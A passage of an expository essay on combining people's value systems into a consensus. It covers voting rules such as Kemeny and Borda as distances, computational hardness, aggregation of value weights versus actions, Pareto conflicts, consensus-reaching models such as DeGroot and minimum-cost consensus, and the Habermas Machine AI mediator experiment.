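| Group | Rankings | Kemeny ranking |
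|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 4 × safety, privacy, fairness; 3 × privacy, fairness, safety; 3 × fairness, safety, privacy | safety, privacy, fairness |
| Five people | 3 × safety, fairness, privacy; 2 × fairness, safety, privacy | safety, fairness, privacy |
| All fifteen | all of the above | fairness, safety, privacy |

Each group ranks safety first, but together they rank fairness first, because fairness beats each of the other two values by eight votes to seven. This breaks no axiom because the two groups' full rankings differed. Still, if two city districts had each ranked safety first, they would be entitled to an explanation of why the combined ranking did not.

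### Voting rules as distances

Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, in *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules*, describe a common structure that covers Kemeny, Borda and many other rules. It has two ingredients. One is a class of profiles in which the winner is beyond dispute, where a profile is the full list of everyone's rankings. The other is a distance between profiles. For any actual profile, the rule finds the nearest undisputed one and declares its winner. Applied to the five people above, four familiar rules look like this:

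| Rule | The winner is beyond dispute when | One unit of change | Winner in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | everyone submits the same ranking | swapping two neighbours in one ranking | safety, after 4 swaps |
| Borda | everyone puts the same value first | swapping two neighbours in one ranking | privacy, after 3 swaps |
| Dodgson | one value beats every other by a majority | swapping two neighbours in one ranking | safety, after 0 swaps |
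| Plurality | everyone puts the same value first | replacing one person's whole ranking | safety, after 2 replacements |

For Borda, the number of swaps needed to bring a value to the top of a ranking is the number of values above it. Over all five people, this adds up to 4 for safety, 3 for privacy and 8 for fairness. The value with the smallest sum has the most Borda points. Elkind and colleagues credit this description of Borda to Farkas and Nitzan, the description of plurality to Nitzan, and the descriptions of Kemeny and Dodgson to Meskanen and Nurmi.

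In this framework, Kemeny and Borda use the same measure of change and differ only in what they count as agreement, which is the entire ranking for Kemeny and the top value for Borda. Exponents also fit this framework. Replacing Borda's total number of swaps with the largest number for any one person gives the threshold rule, which picks the value whose worst position is best. In the example, that value is privacy, which nobody ranks below second.

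Campbell and Nitzan, extending work by Lerer and Nitzan, showed in 1986 that if any distance is allowed, essentially every voting rule can be described as choosing the closest consensus, provided each alternative is the sole winner for some profile. A dictatorship meets this condition because the dictator can rank any alternative first. Even a rule that always copies the first member's preferences therefore returns the "closest consensus" under some contrived distance. Showing that a method minimises a distance is no argument for the method unless the choice of distance is also defended.

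To restore some content, Elkind and colleagues allow only votewise distances. These measure the distance between two rankings for each person, then combine the results with a fixed formula, such as a sum, a maximum or an ℓp distance. The formula of Abia and colleagues has this form. If the combining formula treats everyone alike, so does the resulting rule, which therefore cannot be a dictatorship. The restriction also excludes some respectable methods, such as the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places until one is left. Elkind and colleagues prove that no votewise distance produces this rule from any of the standard kinds of agreement if the distance treats all alternatives alike and the combining formula is reasonable. *Rationalizations of Condorcet-Consistent Rules via Distances of Hamming Type* (2010) gives distance-based descriptions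 of two more rules, Young's and Maximin, and notes that only some rules with several rounds of elimination still lacked one.

In Elkind and colleagues' catalogue, every votewise description of a common rule uses either p = 1 or p = ∞, and they say they see no obvious reason for this. The derivation of Borda from squared positions is an example with p = 2. If the distance between two rankings is the square root of their summed squared position gaps, consensus requires agreement on the entire ranking, and individual distances are combined with p = 2, the winner is the Borda winner. So intermediate exponents can also describe a common voting rule, though only when the data are positions.

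### Rankings as noisy guesses

If nearly any voting rule can be described as minimizing some distance, counting pairwise disagreements needs a justification other than geometry. Condorcet's view of voting may provide one. He assumed that one answer is objectively best and that people disagree because they make mistakes, so the group should look for the answer that makes the observed votes most likely.

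Suppose there is a true ranking of the values, and each person independently gets each pair right with probability q, where q is above one half. (Answers that form a cycle do not count, so that everyone ends up with a ranking.) Every disagreement between a person and the true ranking then multiplies the probability of the data by (1 − q)/q, compared with what it would be if the person had agreed. The likelihood of a candidate ranking is therefore proportional to

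[(1 − q)/q]^D

where D is its total Kendall distance from everyone's rankings. The base is below 1, so the most likely ranking is the one with the smallest D, which is Kemeny's. With q = 0.6, each disagreement multiplies the likelihood by 2/3. In the five-person example, safety, privacy, fairness has D = 4 and privacy, safety, fairness has D = 5, so the majority's ranking is 1.5 times as likely to be the true one.

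*Good Rationalizations of Voting Rules* gives conditions under which this statistical interpretation of a rule and the distance interpretation coincide, and uses them to classify Kemeny, plurality, Borda and the single transferable vote.

The error model is a natural justification for Kemeny's rule when a panel of engineers ranks designs by durability, but it is much less convincing for value systems. It implies that a resident who puts privacy above safety is mistaken if the true order is the reverse, whereas the reason for combining value systems was that people differ in what they care about. The model is more plausible one step earlier, when a program estimates a resident's ranking from a few written sentences, because the program will get some pairs wrong. Kemeny's rule could then combine several noisy estimates of the same person's ranking.

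### How hard it is to compute

Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no algorithm can be fast on every large instance unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The majority's preferences can be drawn as arrows, each running from the preferred alternative in a pair to the other and labelled with the margin. A ranking can respect every arrow only if the arrows form no cycle. The Kemeny problem is to find the set of arrows with the smallest total margin whose reversal removes every cycle. This is difficult because cycles can overlap in so many ways that reversing an arrow to break one may create another.

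The problem is hard even for small groups. It is trivial with two voters, because either voter's ranking is optimal, but Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that it is hard with four, and with any larger even number. Odd numbers were harder to settle because an odd group can never tie on a pair, so a hard instance must account for an arrow between every two alternatives. Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues proved hardness for seven voters in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017). Peters later proved it for three, answering a question that Dwork and colleagues had asked 25 years earlier. Two extra voters with exactly opposite rankings cancel out, so hardness for three carries over to every larger odd number.

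OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the construction behind this proof in July 2026, and Peters simplified it and had it checked in the proof language Lean. The construction starts from a problem known to be hard, dividing the points of a network into a left and a right half so that as many links as possible run between the halves. Each point becomes a bundle of alternatives with exactly two orders that minimize the total distance to the ballots, one standing for left and one for right. Each link adds two more alternatives, and the total distance falls by a fixed amount if the ends of the link are on opposite sides. A fast method for finding the Kemeny ranking of the three resulting ballots would therefore also give a fast method for dividing the network. Peters notes that the squared and largest-distance versions are also hard for three voters.

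These results matter less for value systems because the difficulty grows with the number of alternatives, and value aggregation usually involves many people and few values. Bachmeier and colleagues have in mind cases like search engines, where a few "voters" rank many web pages. The five values in the Dutch survey have 120 possible rankings and ten values have about 3.6 million, so a computer can try them all. Twenty values have 2.4 quintillion, but a program doesn't need to list them. The best order for the lower places depends on which values fill the top places, but not on how those values are ordered, so the program only has to work through the million or so possible sets of top values. The difficulty becomes a real obstacle if the group ranks hundreds of budget proposals instead of values.

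In that case, Spearman's footrule gives a fast approximation. It measures the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each item moves. In the five-person example, placing safety first adds 0 for each of the three people who rank it first and 2 for each of the two who rank it last, for a total of 4, wherever privacy and fairness go. Finding the ranking with the smallest total distance is therefore an assignment problem, like matching workers to jobs, and standard algorithms solve it quickly. Here the best ranking is safety, privacy, fairness, with a total distance of 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, which is the same ranking as Kemeny's.

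The two can differ, but the footrule ranking never has more than twice the smallest possible total Kendall distance. A swap of neighbours moves two items by one place each, so the footrule distance is at most twice the Kendall distance. Diaconis and Graham proved in 1977 that it is also at least as large as the Kendall distance. The footrule ranking's total Kendall distance is therefore no larger than its total footrule distance, which is no larger than the Kemeny ranking's total footrule distance. That total is in turn at most twice the Kemeny ranking's total Kendall distance.

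A factor of two is a loose guarantee. Choosing the member's ranking with the smallest total distance from the others also achieves it, because the distance between any two members' rankings is at most the sum of their distances from the Kemeny ranking.

### What a ranking leaves undecided

Abia and colleagues object that Kemeny's rule ignores people's judgements of actions. But even when everyone shares the same judgements, a ranking can be too little information to decide whether a norm is acceptable. In the shared building, four of the five stakeholders give privacy more weight than safety, so the Kemeny ranking puts privacy first. The proposed camera norm scores +0.6 for safety and −0.4 for privacy. If safety has weight x and privacy has weight 1 − x, the norm's total score is 0.6x − 0.4(1 − x) = x − 0.4. Putting privacy first only requires x to be below 0.5. The cameras are acceptable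 if x is between 0.4 and 0.5 and unacceptable if it is below 0.4, so the ranking is compatible with either decision.

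## Fitting the consensus to people's decisions

People who want a consensus value system for making decisions can judge it by the decisions it leads to. Abia Alonso and colleagues point out that a good compromise between value systems need not be a good compromise between the decisions that follow from them. Their remedy, minimal decision divergence, is to choose the consensus that leads to decisions as similar as possible to those that each person's own value system would produce. In a participatory budget, for example, each resident's value system would lead to a set of funded projects, and the aim is to find one value system whose set is as close as possible to everyone's.

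The principle does not specify how to measure the difference between decisions. Abia and colleagues mention comparing actions in pairs, comparing complete rankings of actions, or comparing numerical scores. These measures can lead to different consensuses. Suppose three people score a norm at +0.1, +0.1 and −0.5. Adopting the norm would match the decisions of two of the three, but the average score is −0.1, so reproducing the average would mean rejecting the norm.

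### Two ways to choose the weights

In a master's thesis, Abia Alonso (2025) worked out the version with numerical scores and compared it with a method that looks only at value weights. Both methods assume that everyone shares the same judgements of actions and that only the weights differ. Let xᵢ(v) be the weight that person i gives to value v, and let g(v,a) be the shared judgement of action a by that value, from −1 to +1. Person i's score for the action is then

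Jᵢ(a) = Σᵥ xᵢ(v) g(v,a)

The consensus has weights x(v), which must be non-negative and sum to one, and these give each action a consensus score J(a).

Value-oriented aggregation chooses the weights closest to people's own weights, by minimising

[ Σᵢ Σᵥ |xᵢ(v) − x(v)|ᵖ ]^(1/p)

This is the ℓp method applied to value weights, with equal influence for everyone. Action-oriented aggregation instead chooses the weights that bring the scores closest to people's own scores, by minimising

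[ Σᵢ Σₐ |Jᵢ(a) − J(a)|ᵖ ]^(1/p)

The full version adds a matching term for the score of not doing each action.

The two formulas are closely related, because the gap in scores for an action is the sum of the gaps in weights, each multiplied by the corresponding judgement. A disagreement about weights therefore affects the action-oriented method only if it changes the score of some action on the list. If every action is judged the same under two values, any division of their combined weight between them fits equally well.

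Abia Alonso proves that both problems are convex for every p of at least 1, because each gap is a linear function of the consensus weights, the ℓp distance is convex, and the permitted weights form a convex set. The proof depends on using scores. A distance that counted how many funded projects differ would jump whenever a tiny change in the weights pushed a project out of the budget, so the result would no longer apply.

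Abia Alonso also concludes that for p above 1 there is only one best set of weights. This is true of the value-oriented method when p is finite, but the action-oriented method also needs enough actions, because two sets of weights that give every listed action the same score fit people's decisions equally well. Since weights sum to one, determining the weights of four values generally takes at least three independent scores.

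### When the two methods agree

At p = 2, the average of people's weights is optimal under both methods. When a group shares its judgements, average weights give every action the average of people's scores, which minimises decision divergence, at least as measured by squared gaps in scores. The action-oriented method can therefore improve on averaging only at other exponents.

The methods also agree when there are only two values. The gap in scores then equals the gap in weights multiplied by the difference between the two judgements, so both methods minimise the same quantity up to a constant factor. In the camera example, that difference is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1, and every consensus in the earlier table is also the action-oriented consensus. With two people, the point halfway between them is optimal under both methods for every exponent.

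Outside these cases the results tend to differ. Abia Alonso ran simulations with random weights and judgements, varying the number of actions from one to ten, and checked how often the two methods ranked the values in the same order. At p = 1, the rankings matched in 80% of the trials with three people and three values, 20% with five of each, and none with ten of each. At p = ∞, the figures were 90%, 30% and 30%. Ties probably explain part of the disagreement, since one or two actions leave the action-oriented weights of ten values largely undetermined.

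### Commuting by car, and the European data

Abia Alonso illustrates the difference with three people who each care about a single value: individual freedom, environmentalism or transport efficiency. The only action is commuting by private car in a congested city. This action scores +1 on freedom and −1 on the other two values, so the three people's scores are +1, −1 and −1.

Value-oriented aggregation gives each value a weight of one third. (At p = 1 this is only one of many answers, because every possible set of weights has the same total distance.) Action-oriented aggregation aims at the median, mean or midpoint of the scores, depending on p:

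| Exponent p | Consensus score for commuting by car | Weight on freedom | Weight on the other two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The thesis splits the last column equally between environmentalism and transport efficiency, but any other split fits just as well, because the action rates −1 under both values. The weights also no longer summarise the group's priorities; they are only numbers that reproduce the right score. One person in three cares only about freedom, yet freedom gets no weight at p = 1 and half of the weight at p = ∞.

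The same problem affects a larger test on the European Values Study. Abia Alonso used the 2017 survey, with about 50,000 usable responses from 36 countries, and added liberalism and conservatism to the two values that Lera-Leri and colleagues had studied, religiousness and permissiveness. Each country's weights on religiousness and permissiveness reflect the shares of people who do and do not call religion important. Its weights on liberalism and conservatism reflect the shares who place themselves on the political left and right. Each pair of weights sums to one half. The two actions are parenthood by homosexual couples and divorce, and the shared judgements are European averages.

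The two methods give identical weights at p = 2 and similar ones at p = 1. At p = ∞, Abia Alonso finds very significant differences, shown in the first two columns of figures below. The third column gives another set of weights that fits the two actions as well as those in the second column.

| | Value-oriented | Action-oriented | Same scores, other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religiousness | 0.285 | 0.257 | 0.348 |
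| Permissiveness | 0.215 | 0.090 | 0.190 |
| Liberalism | 0.237 | 0.341 | 0.248 |
| Conservatism | 0.263 | 0.312 | 0.215 |
| Score for divorce | 0.237 | 0.219 | 0.219 |
| Score for homosexual parenthood | −0.058 | −0.072 | −0.072 |

Liberalism ranks first in the second column and religiousness in the third, so the action-oriented method does not determine which value ranks first for Europe. The two methods also produce nearly the same scores, which the action-oriented method is supposed to improve. The published action-oriented weights on religiousness and permissiveness add up to about 0.35, although the weights on these two values add up to 0.5 in every country.

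### Personal or shared judgements

The thesis assumes shared judgements because of an objection to the method of Lera-Leri and colleagues, which combines people's priorities separately from their judgements. The objection is that how much priority people give to a value depends on what they take it to mean. In the gun example, both people give security high priority. The method keeps that priority but attaches it to an averaged judgement, under which perhaps neither would have put security first. Abia and colleagues add that someone whose ranking of values matches the consensus exactly can still feel unrepresented by it.

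Shared judgements remove this problem because everyone's weights refer to the same things. They also make data collection easier, since researchers need to estimate only each person's preferences. However, the earlier step of identifying the values becomes harder, because a label such as "security" is not enough and someone must specify how every action is judged against that value. People who interpret the value differently cannot express their own view. With personal judgements, the values are easy to list, but researchers need far more information about each person.

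Abia and colleagues recommend personal judgements when differences are small, as in a high-crime city where preliminary surveys have found that residents view security similarly. Shared judgements suit technical matters such as choosing a driving route, where fuel use can measure sustainability and road risk can measure security. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make the same division in their work on learning value systems. A given function scores the options by each value for everybody, and people differ only in how they combine these scores. They warn that the combination depends on the units of measurement. If the safety scores double, for example, a person's weight on safety has to halve relative to their other weights to express the same preferences.

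The recommendation to use shared judgements for polarised issues such as guns is harder to follow. Abia Alonso and colleagues accept that everyone would first have to agree on a common definition, but the two sides dispute what security means. Splitting security into two values avoids imposing one side's definition, but it adds another weight to estimate, so the action-oriented method needs more actions to determine the weights. A group could also leave out the values on which its members disagree too much.

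### A norm that everyone favours

The objection to separate aggregation has a sharper form. When Ana and Ben both favoured a proposal, the averages of their weights and judgements gave it a score of zero. With slightly different figures, the consensus opposes a norm that everyone supports:

| | Weights on the two values | Judgements of the norm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.9 and 0.1 | +0.5 and −1 | +0.35 |
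| Person B | 0.1 and 0.9 | −1 and +0.5 | +0.35 |
| Averages | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.25 and −0.25 | −0.25 |

Changing the exponent does not help, because the midpoint between two people is optimal for every p.

The average of the two scores is +0.35, which is 0.60 more than the score from the averaged parts. This error equals the covariance between weights and judgements, added up over the two values. Covariance measures how far the people who give a value more weight than average also judge the norm more favourably by it. Averaging weights and judgements separately ignores this relationship. When everyone has the same weights or everyone has the same judgements, the covariance is zero and there is no error. The error is largest when people stress the values that support what they already favour, which seems common in political disputes.

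In this example, fitting the weights to decisions cannot correct the consensus if the group has already averaged the judgements. Both averages are −0.25, so every possible set of weights gives −0.25. If the consensus uses A's judgements instead, the only weights that produce +0.35 are 0.9 and 0.1, which makes it a copy of A's value system. Using B's judgements likewise produces a copy of B's. Any other solution needs judgements that neither of them holds, such as +0.35 for both values.

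Shared judgements do not preserve the agreement either. If the group settles on A's judgements, B's weights give the norm a score of 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.85. The method would then treat B as strongly opposed to a norm that B supports. Because the scores would no longer be unanimous, the method's result could not violate unanimity.

A classic theorem suggests that choosing a different average won't solve the problem. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, considered groups whose members have both beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and utilities. They required the group's beliefs to depend only on the members' beliefs, and its utilities only on the members' utilities. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when another would be better for everyone.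 They proved that the group's beliefs must then be those of a single member, a dictator.

Expected utility has the same form as a value system's calculation. It multiplies the probability of each possible state of the world by the utility of an action in that state, and adds up the results. Value weights correspond to probabilities, since both are non-negative and sum to one, and judgements correspond to utilities. The theorem is about beliefs, so it does not automatically apply to value systems, but it gives good reason to doubt that a better pair of separate formulas would always respect unanimity.

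*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that a group can be rational and satisfy a weaker unanimity requirement if it combines utilities linearly and beliefs geometrically. This would not save the norm in the example, because the geometric means of A's and B's weights are equal. The consensus weights are again 0.5 and 0.5, and the score is again −0.25.

A consensus can contradict a decision everyone agrees on even when people disagree only about probabilities. *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring, 2005) describes two partners considering an investment that returns ten times its cost if two independent events both occur, and nothing otherwise. It is worth making if the chance of success is above 10%. One partner gives the events probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. Each therefore puts the chance of success at 9% and would decline.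 Averaging their probabilities gives 50% for each event and 25% for success, so the group invests. Using geometric means would avoid the conflict here, but Nehring proves that for some more complicated decisions, no method that treats people equally and combines each probability separately can always avoid it.

### Agreement for opposed reasons

All of this counts against separate aggregation only if a group should follow its members' unanimous preferences, a requirement known as the Pareto principle. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) denies that a group always should. He calls unanimity spurious when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons.

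In one of Mongin's examples, a poor country is deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. The "cynics" want the traditional way of life to end but don't want the poor to become better off, because they may then demand more political power. The "sentimentalists" want life to be more convenient for the poor but regret losing the traditional way of life. Both groups support the bridge, since each cares more about the effect it likes. This is the situation of A and B, who disagree about whether each value counts for or against the norm.

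Mongin argues that an impartial observer needs reasons for ranking one option above another. A preference alone is not a reason, even if everyone shares it, because it may reflect mere taste or overlook important consequences. The observer must therefore rely on people's reasons for their preferences, and here those reasons conflict. To support the bridge, the observer would have to side with either the cynics or the sentimentalists, and unanimity does not indicate which. Similarly, in the calculation for A and B, the only consensus that reproduces their shared score with either person's judgements is that person's entire value system.

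Sher (2020), in *How perspective-based aggregation undermines the Pareto principle*, extends the argument from people's reasons to the broader perspectives behind them.

If Mongin is right, overruling A and B is not automatically a mistake. But his argument does not support the score of −0.25, because he holds that spurious unanimity does not commit the observer either way. The negative score comes from averaging two opposed sets of judgements into a set that nobody holds, and this average is no better a reason for a decision than the agreement between A and B.

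Nehring's answer depends on whose interests are at stake. When people decide about their own affairs, as the two investors do, the case for respecting unanimity is strong, because an outsider who overrules them is claiming to know better than all of them. The case is weak if the same two people are trustees investing a child's inheritance, because their preferences then matter only as evidence about what is good for the child.

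This distinction is more useful for choosing norms than judging the Pareto principle in general. If A and B are the only people who will live under the norm, rejecting it because of their averaged judgements benefits neither. If they sit on a committee that sets rules for others, their opposed reasons suggest that at least one of them may be wrong about the norm's effects. Nehring also notes that the argument for unanimity assumes people care only about the outcome. Judges may also care about the precedent a ruling sets, and members of a group may care which value system it adopts if the group will use it again.

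### Dependence on the list of actions

Action-oriented aggregation requires a list of actions in advance. Abia Alonso recommends it when the options are known, as in participatory budgets and disaster response, and prefers value-oriented aggregation when they are not, such as when a charity wants to learn its donors' priorities. The work grows with the number of actions, so for very long lists Abia and colleagues suggest using a sample of the actions, which gives an approximate answer.

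Every action on the list counts equally in the formula, so entering three nearly identical versions of a proposal roughly triples its influence on the weights. Whoever compiles the list therefore has some control over the consensus, even if everyone reports their values honestly.

A consensus that fits the listed actions may also fail on new ones. Suppose European policymakers consider state funding for religious schools in addition to divorce and homosexual parenthood, and that it scores +0.5 by religiousness, −0.5 by liberalism and zero by the other two values. The published action-oriented weights give it −0.04, while the alternative weights, which produce the same scores for the first two actions, give it +0.05. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define two such formulas as equivalent only over a particular set of options, so these two are equivalent for the first two actions but not for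 all three.

In the commuting example, the p = 1 consensus gives freedom no weight. If the city later considers a night-time curfew, the consensus will not count the loss of freedom, although a third of the group cares only about freedom. The city can quickly refit the weights once it has judged the curfew by all three values. But its official values would then change with its agenda, which would make them hard to use as a standing guide to policy.

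## Reaching consensus through rounds of revision

The methods so far take everyone's views as fixed and calculate a value system from them. In another tradition of research on group decisions, people move towards consensus by revising their views. Abia and colleagues see this as imposing less on people. People in a discussion can compromise voluntarily and may hear an argument they had overlooked, whereas a formula can return a value system that nobody has accepted.

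### The basic process

A consensus-reaching process repeats a few steps:

1. Each person states their preferences.
2. A moderator or a program measures how much the group agrees.
3. If agreement has reached a threshold chosen in advance, or time has run out, the process ends.
4. Otherwise, the moderator finds out who is furthest from the rest, and on which questions.
5. The moderator suggests changes to those people, they revise their preferences or refuse, and the process returns to step 2.

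Suppose the five stakeholders in the camera example want everyone's weight on safety to be within 0.1 of the group's mean. In each round the moderator asks the person furthest from the mean to move halfway towards it, and that person agrees.

| Round | Who moves | Old weight on safety | New weight on safety | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 2 | E | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
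| 3 | A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 4 | E | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 5 | A | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 6 | B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The process ends after six rounds, with the mean down from 0.38 to 0.32. Asking the furthest person to move favours the majority, because the outlier does most of the moving and the mean shifts as a result.

In early systems, the moderator was a person. *A DSS for Consensus Reaching Using Fuzzy Linguistic Majority* (Fedrizzi, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 1992) describes a moderator who persuades people through information, argument and bargaining, while a program measures agreement and identifies the troublesome options and people. Herrera-Viedma and colleagues later replaced the moderator with rules that generate the suggestions.

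### Measuring soft consensus

Few groups agree completely. Kacprzyk, Fedrizzi and Nurmi (1992), in *Fuzzy Linguistic Majorities in Group Decision Making and Consensus Reaching*, call full unanimity utopian and often unnecessary. They point out that biologists have a consensus on the importance of natural selection, in the sense of widespread agreement rather than unanimity. Their alternative, soft consensus, is the degree to which it is true that most people agree on most of the options.

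To make this precise, let sₖₗ be the share of pairs of options that persons k and l put in the same order. A function Q turns a share into the degree to which it counts as "most". In the version that Fedrizzi and colleagues use, Q(x) is 0 for shares up to 0.3, 2x − 0.6 for shares between 0.3 and 0.8, and 1 for anything higher. If all people and options are equally important, the degree of consensus among n people is

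C = Q( [2 / n(n − 1)] Σ Q(sₖₗ) )

where the sum runs over all pairs of people.

In the earlier group, three people rank safety first, privacy second and fairness third, and two rank privacy first, fairness second and safety third. Four of the ten pairs of people agree completely. The other six agree on only one comparison in three, so they each score Q(1/3) = 0.07. The average is 0.44, which gives C = 0.28. If the two dissenters move safety up to second, the six pairs agree on two comparisons in three, the average rises to 0.84, and C rises to 1.

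By this measure the group has reached full consensus, but three people still put safety first and two still put privacy first. If the group wants a value system for deciding about cameras, that is the only disagreement that matters. A soft measure therefore needs to give more weight to the comparisons that the decision depends on, and the full version of the formula allows this.

Fedrizzi and colleagues illustrate their system with ten representatives of a small community choosing between a school, a cinema, a shopping centre and a swimming pool. The initial degree of consensus was 0.81. The program suggested working with persons 1, 2 and 8, and flagged the comparison between the cinema and the shopping centre. Consensus then rose to 0.92, 0.99 and finally 1. The example shows how the software works, but it does not show that people persuaded in this way have good reasons to change their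 minds.

Measures that use averages can also hide an outlier. If nineteen people give safety a weight of 0.3 and one gives it 0.9, the average distance from the mean is only 0.057, even though the last person is 0.57 away from it. García-Zamora, Dutta and Martinez (2025), in *Mutual Consensus and its Application in Minimum Cost Consensus Models*, instead use the largest gap between any two people, which is 0.6 here. They prove that any group that meets a threshold on this measure meets the same threshold on the usual ones.

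### DeGroot's repeated averaging

In 1974 Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of how people might reach agreement without a moderator. Each person i divides a total trust of 1 among the members of the group, including themselves. If aᵢⱼ is the trust that i places in j, and xⱼ(t) is j's opinion in round t, then i's next opinion is

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

The levels of trust never change. If the five stakeholders trust everyone equally, each moves to the mean of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 in the first round, and they all stay at 0.38, which is the p = 2 consensus. If trust is spread unevenly, opinions still converge to 0.38, only more slowly, as long as any two people trust each other to the same degree and the group does not split into separate networks. In both cases, iteration is unnecessary because the mean can be calculated directly.

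Unequal trust changes the result. Suppose E places 0.6 of their trust in their own opinion and 0.1 in each of the others', while A to D still trust all five equally. After one round, A to D are at 0.38 and E is at 0.64. After two rounds, A to D are at 0.43 and E is at 0.54. Eventually, all five converge on 0.467.

The limit is a weighted mean of the original opinions, Σ πⱼxⱼ(0), where the long-run influences πⱼ add up to 1 and satisfy

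πⱼ = Σᵢ πᵢ aᵢⱼ

A person is therefore influential if influential people trust them. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare identify this influence as eigenvector centrality, a standard measure of importance in a network. In the example, E has an influence of 1/3 and the others have 1/6 each. The result is again a p = 2 consensus, with these influences as the social influence weights. In the ℓp method someone has to choose the weights openly, whereas here they come from who listens to whom. If E listened to nobody and the others kept listening to E, the whole group would end up at 0.9.

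*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* proves that such averaging leads a large society to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero as the society grows. Whether the society reaches the truth does not depend on how quickly people agree. There may be no true set of value weights, but the condition is still a useful test of whether one person dominates.

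The model leaves out the main reason for talking, which is that people may learn something. They may hear a new argument or discover that "safety" means something different to a neighbour.

### Minimum-cost consensus and who pays for it

In the six-round example, people changed their weights on safety by 0.70 in total, which was more than necessary. Minimum-cost consensus, which Ben-Arieh and Easton introduced in 2007, looks for the cheapest set of changes. Let oₖ be person k's original opinion, xₖ the revised one, cₖ the cost of moving that person by one unit, g the group value and ε the permitted distance from it. The aim is to minimise

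Σₖ cₖ|xₖ − oₖ|, subject to |xₖ − g| ≤ ε for every person k

García-Zamora and colleagues also require g to be an average of the revised opinions.

Suppose moving costs the same for everyone and ε is 0.1. For any given group value, people who are already within 0.1 of it should stay where they are, and everyone else should move just far enough to come within 0.1:

| Group value | A moves | B moves | C moves | D moves | E moves | Total |
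|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The minimum-cost group value is 0.3. A's weight moves to 0.2 and E's to 0.4. The mean of the five revised weights is then 0.3, so the solution also meets the extra requirement.

If ε is zero, everyone has to adopt g, and the total cost is the sum of the gaps between g and the original opinions, with each gap multiplied by cₖ. This is the p = 1 distance, with costs in place of social influence weights, so the method has the same bias towards the middle of the group as the p = 1 solution.

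E makes 0.5 of the total movement of 0.6. The formula minimises the total and ignores how the burden is divided. To keep the largest individual movement as small as possible, the group would choose 0.5, so that A and E each move 0.3, but the total would rise by half. (This works only if g need not be the average of the revised opinions.)

Asking too much of experts who are reluctant to change their preferences may also lead to deadlock (Rodríguez, Labella and Dutta, 2021). Giving these experts a higher cost in the model reduces how much they are asked to change, but it also gives them more influence over the outcome. If everyone has to agree exactly and moving E costs three times as much as moving anyone else, the lowest-cost group value rises from 0.3 to 0.4. If moving E costs more than four times as much, the lowest-cost value is E's own 0.9.

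That could be fair if, for example, E has been attacked in the corridor and would give up a great deal by accepting less safety. It is much harder to defend if E is merely stubborn, and the cost figure doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

Minimum-cost consensus also loses part of the appeal of revision. It calculates the lowest-cost changes, but E still has to be willing to make them. Until E agrees, 0.3 is as much imposed as the result of any other formula.

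### Evidence from real deliberation

Real discussions can go worse than these models suggest. Abia and colleagues mention groupthink, in which pressure for unanimity suppresses dissent, and group polarisation, in which discussion pushes people towards more extreme positions. Four of the five stakeholders favour privacy, so discussion might make them favour it even more. DeGroot's model cannot produce an opinion more extreme than those the group started with, because an average always lies within the range of the numbers averaged.

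Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected residents discuss public issues, are meant to create better conditions for discussion, and France, Canada and Iceland have used them for major national decisions. But research reviewed in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) found that assemblies can bring opinions together or polarise them, and can lead to better or worse decisions.

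In the Delphi method, experts see only an anonymous summary of each other's answers between rounds, which avoids some of the social pressure. Abia and colleagues regard the method as a hybrid because the final result still aggregates the last round of answers.

Saral (2022) notes that when communication is free, groups talk until they fully agree, so the voting rule makes no difference. When talking takes time, Saral expects them to stop as soon as they reach the minimum agreement that the rule requires. A low threshold for soft consensus therefore saves time mostly by letting the group stop before it has convinced the last few dissenters.

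Deliberation can be useful even when it doesn't produce agreement. Abia and colleagues cite research suggesting that it can create a meta-agreement, a shared understanding of the terms and concepts in dispute. In the gun example, the two people might realise they mean different kinds of security, which a method could then treat as separate values. This seems to me a better reason to deliberate than the hope that everyone's weights will converge.

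### The Habermas Machine

Tessler and colleagues built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine and tested it in experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five people communicated only through the mediator to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose which statements to show the group. The members ranked these statements and critiqued the winner, and the system then produced revised statements for another vote. Each question took about 15 minutes.

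In 75 groups, a sixth participant acted as a human mediator. These mediators were trained and promised a bonus for writing the preferred statement, but they were not professionals. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

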